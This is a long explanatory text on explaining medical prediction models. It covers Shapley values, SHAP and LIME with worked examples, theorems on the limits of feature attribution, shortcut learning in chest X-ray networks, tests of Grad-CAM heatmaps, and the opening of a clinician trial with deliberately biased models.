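Many accurate models do not add up separate contributions, so someone has to decide how to divide the credit for a prediction. Take an invented model that predicts the risk of death from two facts:

| | No asthma | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 4% | 2% |
| Old | 16% | 8% |

To measure how much asthma contributes to the 8% risk for an old patient with asthma, we can start from a young patient without asthma, whose risk is 4%, and change one fact at a time. If we add asthma first, the risk falls by 2 points, to 2%. If we change age first, the risk rises to 16%, and adding asthma then lowers it by 8 points, to 8%. The *Shapley value* is the average change over both orders, which is −5 points for asthma. Age adds 12 points if we change it first and 6 if we change it second, so its Shapley value is +9. The two values add up to +4, the difference between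 8% and 4%.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team. For any number n of inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest come from the *baseline*, the case or cases used for comparison. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In the example S is either empty or contains only age, and the fraction is ½ both times.

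The baseline can also be an average over many patients. If the four groups are equally common, the average prediction is 7.5%. The average is 5% among patients with asthma and 12% among old patients. Adding asthma first lowers the prediction by 2.5 points (from 7.5% to 5%), and adding it second lowers it by 4 points (from 12% to 8%). Asthma's attribution is the average of these changes, −3.25 points. The same method gives age +3.75 points. The two attributions add up to +0.5 points, the difference between the 8% prediction and the 7.5% baseline.

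The explanation changes with the baseline, even though the patient, the model and the prediction stay the same. Age matters almost twice as much as asthma when the baseline is the young patient without asthma, but the two matter about equally when it is the average patient. Both explanations are correct, because the first explains why the prediction is 8% rather than 4%, and the second why it is 8% rather than 7.5%. If a chart gives asthma −3.25 without stating the baseline, readers cannot tell which comparison the number describes.

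Some baselines make little sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the common ones, including one that sets every input to zero. In the pneumonia data, this would describe a newborn whose heart rate was normal or missing, because the database recorded both as zero. A reader who didn't know this would take it to describe a newborn with no heartbeat.

### How SHAP and LIME estimate attributions

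A model with 46 inputs has 2⁴⁶ possible sets of inputs, about 70 trillion, so nobody evaluates the whole formula for an ordinary model. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the result from a sample of those sets. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues used 500 sampled sets in one group of tests in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), and took the baseline values from 100 training examples.

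SHAP's estimates of Shapley values can be poor. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared them with exact values on a class of simple models for which exact values are feasible to compute. The estimates essentially never matched the exact values, and they almost never ranked the inputs in the right order.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, instead makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are more like the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

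The invented model has only four possible patients, so LIME's answer is easy to work out. Suppose each changed fact cuts a copy's weight to one ninth. The old patient with asthma then has weight 1, the two patients who differ from her in one fact have 1/9 each, and the young patient without asthma has 1/81. The best-fitting formula gives asthma −7.4 points and old age +6.6. These are close to −8 and +6, the differences that asthma and old age make for this patient when the other fact is held fixed. LIME therefore ranks asthma above age, whereas the Shapley values against the young patient put age well ahead.

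*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Krishna and colleagues measured such disagreements on real models by comparing six attribution methods on four tasks. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the inputs in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was below 0.5. In the invented model the disagreement is harmless, because each method measures something slightly different and we know what each one measures. A doctor who sees only a list of the most important inputs usually does not know this.

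### Patients who cannot exist

These methods estimate the effect of one input by changing it while holding others fixed, which can produce impossible patients. For example, one of the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data is the number of diseases a patient has from a list of ten that includes asthma. Suppose asthma is the only listed disease a patient has. If a method removes the asthma but leaves the count at 1, the count includes a disease the patient no longer has. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's output for her may not be sensible.

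The alternative keeps the correlations among the inputs. It defines v(S) as the average prediction for real patients who share this patient's values for the inputs in S, instead of mixing her values with values from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two approaches give the same results only when the inputs are independent.

The two attributions can differ widely in the invented model. Suppose half of the patients are old, and 90% of the old but only 10% of the young have asthma. The average prediction is then 6.3%. If we break the correlation between age and asthma, asthma gets −2.65 points for the old patient. If we keep it, asthma suggests that a patient is old, so the average prediction for patients with asthma is 7.4%, and adding asthma first raises the prediction by 1.1 points. The average for old patients is 8.8%, and adding asthma after age lowers the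 prediction by 0.8 points. The average of +1.1 and −0.8 is +0.15, so asthma gets a slightly positive attribution even though it halves the predicted risk at every age.

Keeping the correlations avoids impossible patients, but it gives an input credit for the information it carries about other inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can give a large attribution to an input that the model ignores completely. Breaking the correlations is better for a doctor who wants to know how the model uses asthma, as long as she checks that the altered patients could exist. Keeping them is better for someone who wants to know what an asthma diagnosis implies about a patient's predicted risk.

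### What researchers have proved about attributions

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero attribution to mean that changing the input would not affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues found an example of the second reading in a study of who should be allowed into cancer trials. Its authors concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on the result.

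Suppose a model predicts risk from body temperature alone, and its prediction at 39 °C is 8%, which is also its average prediction. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, a property called *completeness*. Temperature is the only input, so its Shapley value is 0, whether the predicted risk is flat around 39 °C or climbs steeply.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem extends to models with many inputs, for every method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

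For the proof, they choose any behaviour of the model near the patient and any attribution, then construct a model that has both by adjusting its output far from the patient, where the change affects the baseline but not her prediction. Two models can therefore have the same attribution for temperature even though one predicts a higher risk if her temperature rises slightly and the other predicts a lower one. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which of the two models produced it. If a rule for reading attributions has at least a 70% chance of recognising any rising model, it will also mistake some falling models for rising ones at least 70% of the time. Ignoring the attribution and guessing "rising" 70% of the time would work equally well.

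The theorem applies only to model classes that are flexible enough, such as neural networks. It does not cover linear models, whose behaviour attributions recover correctly, or inputs that can take only a few values, such as whether a patient has asthma. But attributions for yes/no inputs can mislead too. Suppose a model's predicted risk falls from 12% to 2% with asthma in young patients but rises from 16% to 18% in old ones. When an old patient with asthma is compared with a young patient without it, the attribution for asthma averages these two effects, giving (−10 + 2)/2 = −4 percentage points, even though the old patient's predicted risk would be *lower* without asthma.

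The proof relies on specially constructed models, which ordinary training may not produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on networks trained on eight standard datasets. They tested whether someone could use the attributions to tell which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain slope of the model did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

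The better defence is that SHAP was meant to explain why a prediction differs from the baseline, not what would happen if an input changed a little. This is fair, but many users want to know what such a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that these users run the model on altered inputs and compare the outputs. In one of their examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to the inputs more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Checking how asthma affects the prediction for a single patient takes only two runs, one with asthma and one without.

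*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this theorem as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable demands. That description better fits a result by Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They proved that no attribution method can do all of the following:

- give zero to inputs that the model never uses
- give the sum of two models the sum of their attributions
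- be complete
- rank the inputs in the same order for any two baselines that have the same output

Their proof uses the model x₁ − x₂ and the input (1, 0), where the output is 1. The baselines (−1, −1) and (1, 1) both have an output of 0. The features x₁ and x₂ get attributions of 2 and −1 against the first baseline, but 0 and 1 against the second, so their order is reversed.

I find this result less worrying than it sounds. The model is about as simple as a model can be, and both attributions describe it correctly. They are based on different comparisons, so they should be allowed to differ. I would give up the last demand, but anyone who does so has to report the baseline.

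Jia and colleagues prefer to tell doctors exactly which information determines a prediction. They reduced a model for pancreatic cancer from 5,427 inputs to 83, and its AUC fell only from 0.834 to 0.826. They expected doctors to trust the model more because the remaining inputs included known risk factors such as smoking and diabetes. The pneumonia case shows a weakness in this approach. A doctor would have been reassured to find asthma on a list of inputs, because asthma is a known danger, but the list would not have shown that asthma lowered the model's predicted risk.

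### An input that played no part

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even when they are calculated exactly. They use a model with three inputs, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is x₂, and if x₁ is 0, the output is x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and x₃ appears irrelevant to it. But if all eight possible inputs are equally common, x₃ still has a Shapley value of +1/8, compared with −1/4 for x₁ and −3/8 for x₂.

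They call x₃ *irrelevant*, a term that *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines using two kinds of explanation. An answer to "why this output?" is a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, meaning that no input can be dropped from the set. Here the only such set is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. An answer to "why not another output?" is a minimal set of inputs that could change the output. Here, changing x₁ alone or x₂ alone is enough. An input is irrelevant if it appears in no answer of either kind. Huang and Marques-Silva found models in which irrelevant inputs get larger Shapley values than relevant ones, and others in which a relevant input gets a value of zero.

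*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes an earlier paper's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Much of the dispute comes from the word "influence". The mathematical guarantee covers only inputs that the model doesn't use for anyone, so it doesn't cover an input like x₃, which the model uses for other people.

There is also a reason to give x₃ some credit. Changing x₁ to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1, but only because x₃ is 1. So x₃ affects what would have happened in a different case, although it had no part in this one. An applicant who wants to know which of her data decided her case should get the answer "x₁ and x₂", and a Shapley value is the wrong tool for her. The +1/8 makes more sense for a developer studying how the model treats people in general.

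### True of the model, dangerous as advice

Feature attributions are most useful when they prompt a question. If SHAP had existed in the 1990s and had given asthma a negative value for one patient after another, the Pittsburgh doctors would probably have been as suspicious of those values as they were of the rule. But they would have had to look at patients with asthma to see them, whereas anyone who opens the additive model can see its asthma term. In both cases, the doctors would have realized that something was wrong because of what they knew about asthma.

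Suppose a hospital uses the invented model and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. An old patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 8%, so she goes home, but without intensive care her real risk is 20%. Among 100 patients like her, 8 die if they get the usual care and 20 die if the hospital follows the model. The attribution of −5 for asthma is correct, and the 8% is perfectly calibrated for patients who get the usual care. The problem is that the hospital is using this prediction to decide who should get that care.

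The Pittsburgh researchers knew they were taking this kind of risk. Their database contained only hospital patients, so Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If Caruana and colleagues are right about intensive care, that assumption fails for patients with asthma.

They may be right, but their paper gives no treatment records to confirm it. Another possibility is that doctors who worry about asthma admit people who have it with milder pneumonia, which kills less often. In that case some of these patients might have been safe at home, but if the paper's explanation is right, sending them home could kill them. The attribution would be the same either way, so telling the two explanations apart would require records of how ill the patients were and how doctors treated them.

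Readers of attributions are likely to fill this gap by imagining causes. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) points out that people relate inputs to outcomes this way, and that an explanation that fits what they already believe can strengthen the belief. The asthma problem was easy to catch because the attribution contradicted what doctors knew. A misleading attribution that agreed with their expectations would have been much harder to notice.

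Some researchers now try to estimate causal effects directly. *FADO* estimates how much the average outcome would change if someone set a feature to a high value instead of a low one. It trains a neural network to estimate these effects from a table of data alone, using many artificial tables generated from known causal rules, so that the true effect of every feature is known. On new artificial tables with simple linear rules, the network's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects. When the tables also had hidden confounders, the correlation fell to 0.74. Estimates based on plain correlations between feature and outcome reached about 0.6 in both tests. When a table is compatible with several sets of causal rules, the network in effect averages over them, giving more weight to those that were common in its training.

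FADO can detect causes that attributions miss. If one feature affects the outcome only by changing a second, a model can rely on the second and ignore the first, which then gets a low SHAP value. FADO still counts the first feature as a cause, because changing it would change the outcome.

For the same reason, even a perfect version of this method might not have helped the Pittsburgh doctors. If asthma gets people into intensive care and intensive care saves them, then asthma does lower the risk of death among hospital patients. The method would show asthma as protective, and that would be a claim about the world and not just the model. But the doctors needed to know the effect of sending a patient with asthma home, not the effect of asthma itself, and the database contained no one treated at home.

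Cooper and colleagues ruled out randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, because some severely ill people would have ended up at home. They planned instead to use records from another study, which had followed patients in both settings. They also suggested a randomised trial in which only some doctors would have access to the model, to see whether more patients could stay at home without more deaths.

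## Heatmaps on chest X-rays: testing whether an explanation is right

Doctors noticed the asthma problem because the word "asthma" appeared in a rule they could read. An image model's inputs are unnamed pixel brightness values, and a doctor can't interpret a single pixel. Explanations of image models therefore usually take the form of a *heatmap*, an overlay that marks the pixels said to have mattered for an output. Heatmaps have helped reveal how some models that read chest X-rays went wrong, and researchers have also used chest X-rays to test the heatmaps themselves.

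### A pneumonia detector and its hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested it on other patients from the same two hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.931 at the training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana.

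The 0.931 was misleading even for the training hospitals. When the researchers tested the same network on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. The AUC measures how often a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. In about three-quarters of these pairs in the combined data, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other comes from the NIH. A model gets all of those pairs right if it ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

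To exploit this, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both training hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The token wasn't necessary, though, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

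This shows only that a network could use the hospital as a shortcut. To find out whether the pneumonia detector did, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's pneumonia rate while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the rise at the training hospitals is clear.

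Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, pointed out that many of these teams had taken all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. Any feature that distinguished the two collections therefore also distinguished the positive X-rays from the negative ones.

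They trained networks in the same way, with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and more than 100,000 negative ones from the NIH. The networks performed well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on the original collections produced a similar drop.

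Heatmaps suggested why. They were sometimes bright over the lungs, but also over the left-right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the markers influenced the predictions by swapping them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The swap cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of almost 280 and raised them about a millionfold for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only about four raised the odds for the negative image as much.

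This experiment is much better evidence than the heatmaps alone because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. It is also easy to do, since it only involves editing a digital image, but it explains the model's output and not the patient's condition.

Testing at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals too. If the disease is more common in men everywhere, a network can use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. A lower score elsewhere doesn't prove there is a shortcut either, because the drop could have many causes. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution.

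Better data can help avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

### How a program computes a heatmap

The simplest kind of heatmap shows the slope of the model's score at each pixel:

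1. Run the X-ray through the network and store the value of every node.
2. Take the score S for "pneumonia", before the network converts it into a probability.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find how fast S changes with each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ.
4. Colour each pixel by the size of its slope.

Take an invented network with two pixels and two nodes:

S = 3 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 10) − 2 × max(0, x₂ − 4)

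If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 8, the nodes output 3 and 4, so S = 9 − 8 = 1. Raising x₁ by one adds 3 to the score. Raising x₂ by one adds 3 through the first node but subtracts 2 through the second, so the slope for x₂ is 1. The heatmap therefore shows x₁ as three times as important as x₂.

A variant called *guided backpropagation* drops negative slopes on the way back through the nodes. Here it drops the −2, so both pixels get 3. The resulting picture no longer shows how the score responds to x₂.

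*Grad-CAM*, a very common method for medical images, works with larger areas. Many image networks contain *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a *feature map*, that records how strongly the filter responded in each place. In the network that Zech and colleagues used, the last maps have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the X-ray. Grad-CAM first gives each map Aₖ a weight, αₖ, which is the average slope of the score over the cells of that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

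heat at cell (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, a program enlarges the small grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image.

Suppose there are only two maps, one that responds to hazy patches, with a weight of 0.5, and one that responds to metal, with a weight of 2. In a cell over the lung, the haze map is 12 and the metal map is 0, so the heat is 0.5 × 12 = 6. In a corner cell, the haze map is 0 and the metal map is 3, so the heat is 2 × 3 = 6. Both cells get the same colour, although the score depends on haze in one and on metal in the other.

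### What the model "saw"

People often read a bright patch as "the model looked here". Even when that is right, the patch doesn't show what the model detected, because Grad-CAM adds the maps together and discards the information about which of them contributed. In the example we can guess from the position, but this doesn't always work. Zech and colleagues mention models for pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, which is visible in many of the NIH collection's X-rays of pneumothorax. A network could learn to detect the tube. Its heatmap could then be bright in a medically sensible place, and a doctor might approve of it, but the network would miss patients not yet treated.

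*Activation maximisation* is one way to find out what a network detects. It searches for an image that makes a chosen node respond as strongly as possible. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found that the simple form of this method was not enough to give visual insight into medical imaging models. He had more success with networks that compare parts of a mammogram with typical parts learned from the training images. Their explanations agreed with a radiologist's viewpoint.

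### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

A heatmap meant to explain a model should change if the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until nothing the network had learned was left. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original, by eye and with measures such as rank correlation. They randomised the largest network they tested, which recognised objects in photographs, in 17 stages.

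Plain slopes and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any model. With Integrated Gradients, described in the pneumonia section, the signs of the attributions soon became unrelated to the original ones, but people could still make out the bird in the photograph after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. This is partly because the method multiplies slopes by the input, so the input remains visible even when the slopes are meaningless.

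In a second test, the researchers trained small networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, heatmaps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain slopes both highlighted the right object and passed. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but the earlier failures still matter, because a method that works only on some kinds of picture is risky to use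 on X-rays.

The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image network that processes a picture in patches, and found that the heatmaps changed a great deal after randomisation. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a method that coloured pixels by some meaningless calculation on the weights would pass too.

### Does it agree with radiologists?

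Another test compares heatmaps with outlines that radiologists have drawn. The study that introduced CheXlocalize, a public collection of outlined chest X-rays, tested seven heatmap methods on ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same images to measure how closely radiologists agree.

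The team used two measures. The first is the *overlap*, which is the area shared by the outline and the bright part of the heatmap, divided by the total area they cover. For example, if the outline covers 100 squares, the bright part of the heatmap covers 150, and they share 50, the overlap is 50/200 = 0.25. The second is the *hit rate*, which is how often the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline.

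Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than the second group of radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. It had most trouble with small or irregular shapes, and for lung lesions its overlap was 76% lower. It did better than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where its overlap was more than twice theirs.

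An accurate model can have poor heatmaps. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point on the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. The team could not tell whether the heatmap method had highlighted the wrong place or the network was relying on something other than the device. If the network was relying on something else, the heatmap would fail the test because it was faithful to the model. DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps, which highlighted markers on the X-rays, would also have scored badly, yet the swaps showed that the model did rely on those markers. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures plausibility, and it is evidence of faithfulness only if we already have reason to think that the model uses the same signs as radiologists do.

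*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* noted in August 2026 that Grad-CAM was still widely used, and researchers continue to test it in this way. Earlier that year, *MedicalPatchNet* used the CheXlocalize outlines to compare Grad-CAM and two related methods with a network designed to produce its own explanations. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better agreement than CheXlocalize did. On 912 images from CT scanners, which take X-rays from many angles, Grad-CAM's average overlap with radiologists' outlines was 0.72, and its hit rate was 91%. The few lesions it missed were mostly faint or smaller than 3 millimetres. The networks, images and task all differed from those in CheXlocalize, so these results don't show that Grad-CAM has improved.

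*PulmoX-Net*, also from 2026, relied on clinicians' opinions. They reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray model and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, although 9% of the heatmaps visibly highlighted artefacts. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the review tells us little about how the heatmaps look when the model is wrong. Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, warned in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems "only become clear once you look at many images". (Whether heatmaps help clinicians make better decisions is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

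### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. She calls such a test *severe*. In statistical terms, it must have low rates of both false alarms and missed effects, and someone has to know those rates.

LIME, SHAP and most heatmap programs produce explanations without an error rate or any other indication of how reliable those explanations are. Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy on test cases but usually don't measure the accuracy of its explanations. Many still offer those explanations as a reason to trust the classifier.

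When explanations come without error rates, users can miss serious problems. Wachter and colleagues showed that when a straight line approximates a model around a given point, a feature's weight can be positive, negative or zero, depending on the size of the neighbourhood the line has to fit. A user who sees only the weight cannot tell how sensitive it is to that size. Some researchers have also built a racially biased classifier that passed checks with LIME and SHAP.

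The clinicians' review of PulmoX-Net was a weak test of whether the heatmaps were faithful, because heatmaps from a chest-tube detector could have passed it. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap was a much more severe test. If the markers had not affected the model's output, swapping them would have been very unlikely to shift the odds more than almost all of the 1,000 random swaps did.

Error rates for heatmaps are hard to measure because nobody has a correct heatmap for a real X-ray to compare them with. Researchers can get around this by building tasks with a known answer, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did with its two objects. They could also add an artificial mark to the X-rays of sick patients, train a network on them, confirm that it uses the mark, and count how often the heatmaps show it. The error rates would strictly apply only to such artificial cases, but most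 heatmaps now come without even that.

### From a heatmap to a hypothesis about tissue

All these tests concern the model. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, argue that an explanation should also make claims about the patient that could be proved wrong. They object to treating an expert's approval as the final test of a heatmap, because scientists judge explanations by their testable consequences. They build on a framework for *falsifiable explanations* that Schuhmacher and colleagues introduced in 2022.

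The framework separates the sample from the data. Let s be a piece of tissue from an identified patient. A first experiment, such as staining the tissue and photographing it under a microscope, produces an image x. The model takes x and returns a label y and a heatmap h. On this view, the explanation is a hypothesis H that connects h with s, not h alone. H also predicts what further experiments on the same tissue will find.

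In the main example, a network sorts thin slices of tissue into "cancerous" and "cancer-free". The hypothesis is that the bright areas of the heatmap show where the tumour is. A laboratory could test this by staining the slice for the products of genes known to drive cancer and checking whether the stain appears in the bright areas. It could also cut out those areas with a laser and look for cancer-causing mutations in their DNA. If the bright areas were healthy, the hypothesis would be false for that slice, which would cast doubt on the heatmap and the network.

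Unlike a heatmap alone, the hypothesis is a claim about the tissue, so it can fail in this way. It can also be tested for an individual patient. If a pathologist doubts one result, perhaps because a new hospital prepares its slices differently, the laboratory can check the explanation for that slice. Because the experiments rely on different equipment and assumptions, they are unlikely to all support a false hypothesis by accident.

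But the hypothesis can be true even if the network doesn't use the tumour. Suppose pathologists had marked tumours with ink before photographing the slices, and the network had learned to detect ink. The bright areas would contain tumour, and every laboratory test would confirm it. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the image, for example by removing the ink, and see whether the output changed. An explanation that is supposed to hold for both the model and the patient needs image edits to test what the network uses and laboratory experiments to test what the tissue contains.

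Boge and Mosig also suggest how explanations could include causes. A network for lung cancer could produce one heatmap for tumour and another for tar deposits. If both show up, one can hypothesise that smoking caused the patient's cancer, and use chemical tests to check for tar. These tests are weaker than the one in the tumour example. They can refute the hypothesis by finding no tar, but they can't show that tar caused this tumour, since a smoker can get a cancer that she would have had anyway.

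### The colon cancer study

Boge and Mosig show how this might work with a real model, using a 2023 study by Niehues and colleagues, who trained a network to sort colon tumours into two types from images of stained tissue. Tumours of one type have *microsatellite instability*, meaning they accumulate errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. The others are microsatellite-stable. The researchers used Grad-CAM to find the image areas that counted towards each type.

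In stable tumours, the bright areas were well organised and rich in stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumour cells. In unstable ones, they tended to contain poorly formed glands, and immune cells had moved into the stroma. This matched what pathologists had already observed. The agreement is encouraging, but it relies on people's descriptions of the bright areas, so it has the same weakness as the clinicians' ratings.

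Boge and Mosig treat the descriptions as hypotheses instead. A laboratory could stain for immune cells, or cut out the bright areas and measure their gene activity or protein content. The hypotheses would first need to be more specific. "Immune cells have moved into the stroma" is hard to refute, because most tissue contains some immune cells. A more specific version, which a cell count could refute, might say that the bright areas contain at least twice as many immune cells per square millimetre as the rest of the stroma on the same slide.

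Boge and Mosig also propose using the hypotheses to build a different model. Separate programs would first locate the tumour, the stroma, the immune cells and the glands, and a final classifier would use only these results. A laboratory could then check each step. This would avoid some of the uncertainty about what a bright patch means, because the classifier's inputs would already have names, like those of the pneumonia risk model. They call the proposal speculative and stress that the new model might be no more accurate and work no better at other hospitals.

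### What it costs, and who has done it

Testing explanations in this way takes tissue, equipment and time. The hospital has to keep the sample and be able to match it to the image. Someone has to form a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong, and each new task needs its own hypothesis. Cancer samples suit the framework because pathologists already have the tissue and many ways of examining it. With a chest X-ray, the lung tissue is still in the patient, and no doctor would remove a piece to check a heatmap. A CT scan on the same day could often show whether a bright area on the heatmap contained diseased lung, but it would expose the patient to more radiation.

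Boge and Mosig found that researchers rarely test such explanations in the laboratory. They describe several pathology studies, including the one by Niehues and colleagues, whose explanations researchers could have tested this way, but no one had done so systematically. Trials of whether AI systems work are much more common. A review that Boge and Mosig cite found 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice within about five years.

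They don't think every system needs this kind of scrutiny. If a model has done well in trials and keeps working in many hospitals, doctors may be able to manage without an explanation. The need for one becomes obvious when the model fails and nobody knows why, but by then it may be too late to run the experiments. The NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues used date from 1992 to 2015, so nobody can now examine what was in those patients' lungs at the time.

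## Clinicians given a biased model: a randomised test of explanations

Few hospitals will test heatmaps in a laboratory, but they may hope their doctors will notice a bad one. The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical AI software, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. A doctor who sees that a pneumonia model's heatmap highlights the patient's bones should then know to ignore the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians do this.

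### The experiment

The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they worked through up to nine *vignettes*, short case descriptions with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Every patient had acute respiratory failure, meaning that the lungs had suddenly stopped working adequately. The clinicians judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient could have more than one of these conditions. The diagnosis matters because doctors give antibiotics for pneumonia, drugs that remove fluid for heart failure, and often steroids for COPD.

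The clinicians worked through the first two vignettes without a model, to measure their unaided accuracy. In the next six, a model gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. Its predictions were standard in three of these vignettes and deliberately biased in the other three. The last vignette had advice from an imaginary colleague instead. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone. The heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM and appeared whenever a score was above 50.

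trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the three biases:

- a high score for heart failure for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- a high score for pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over
- a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray

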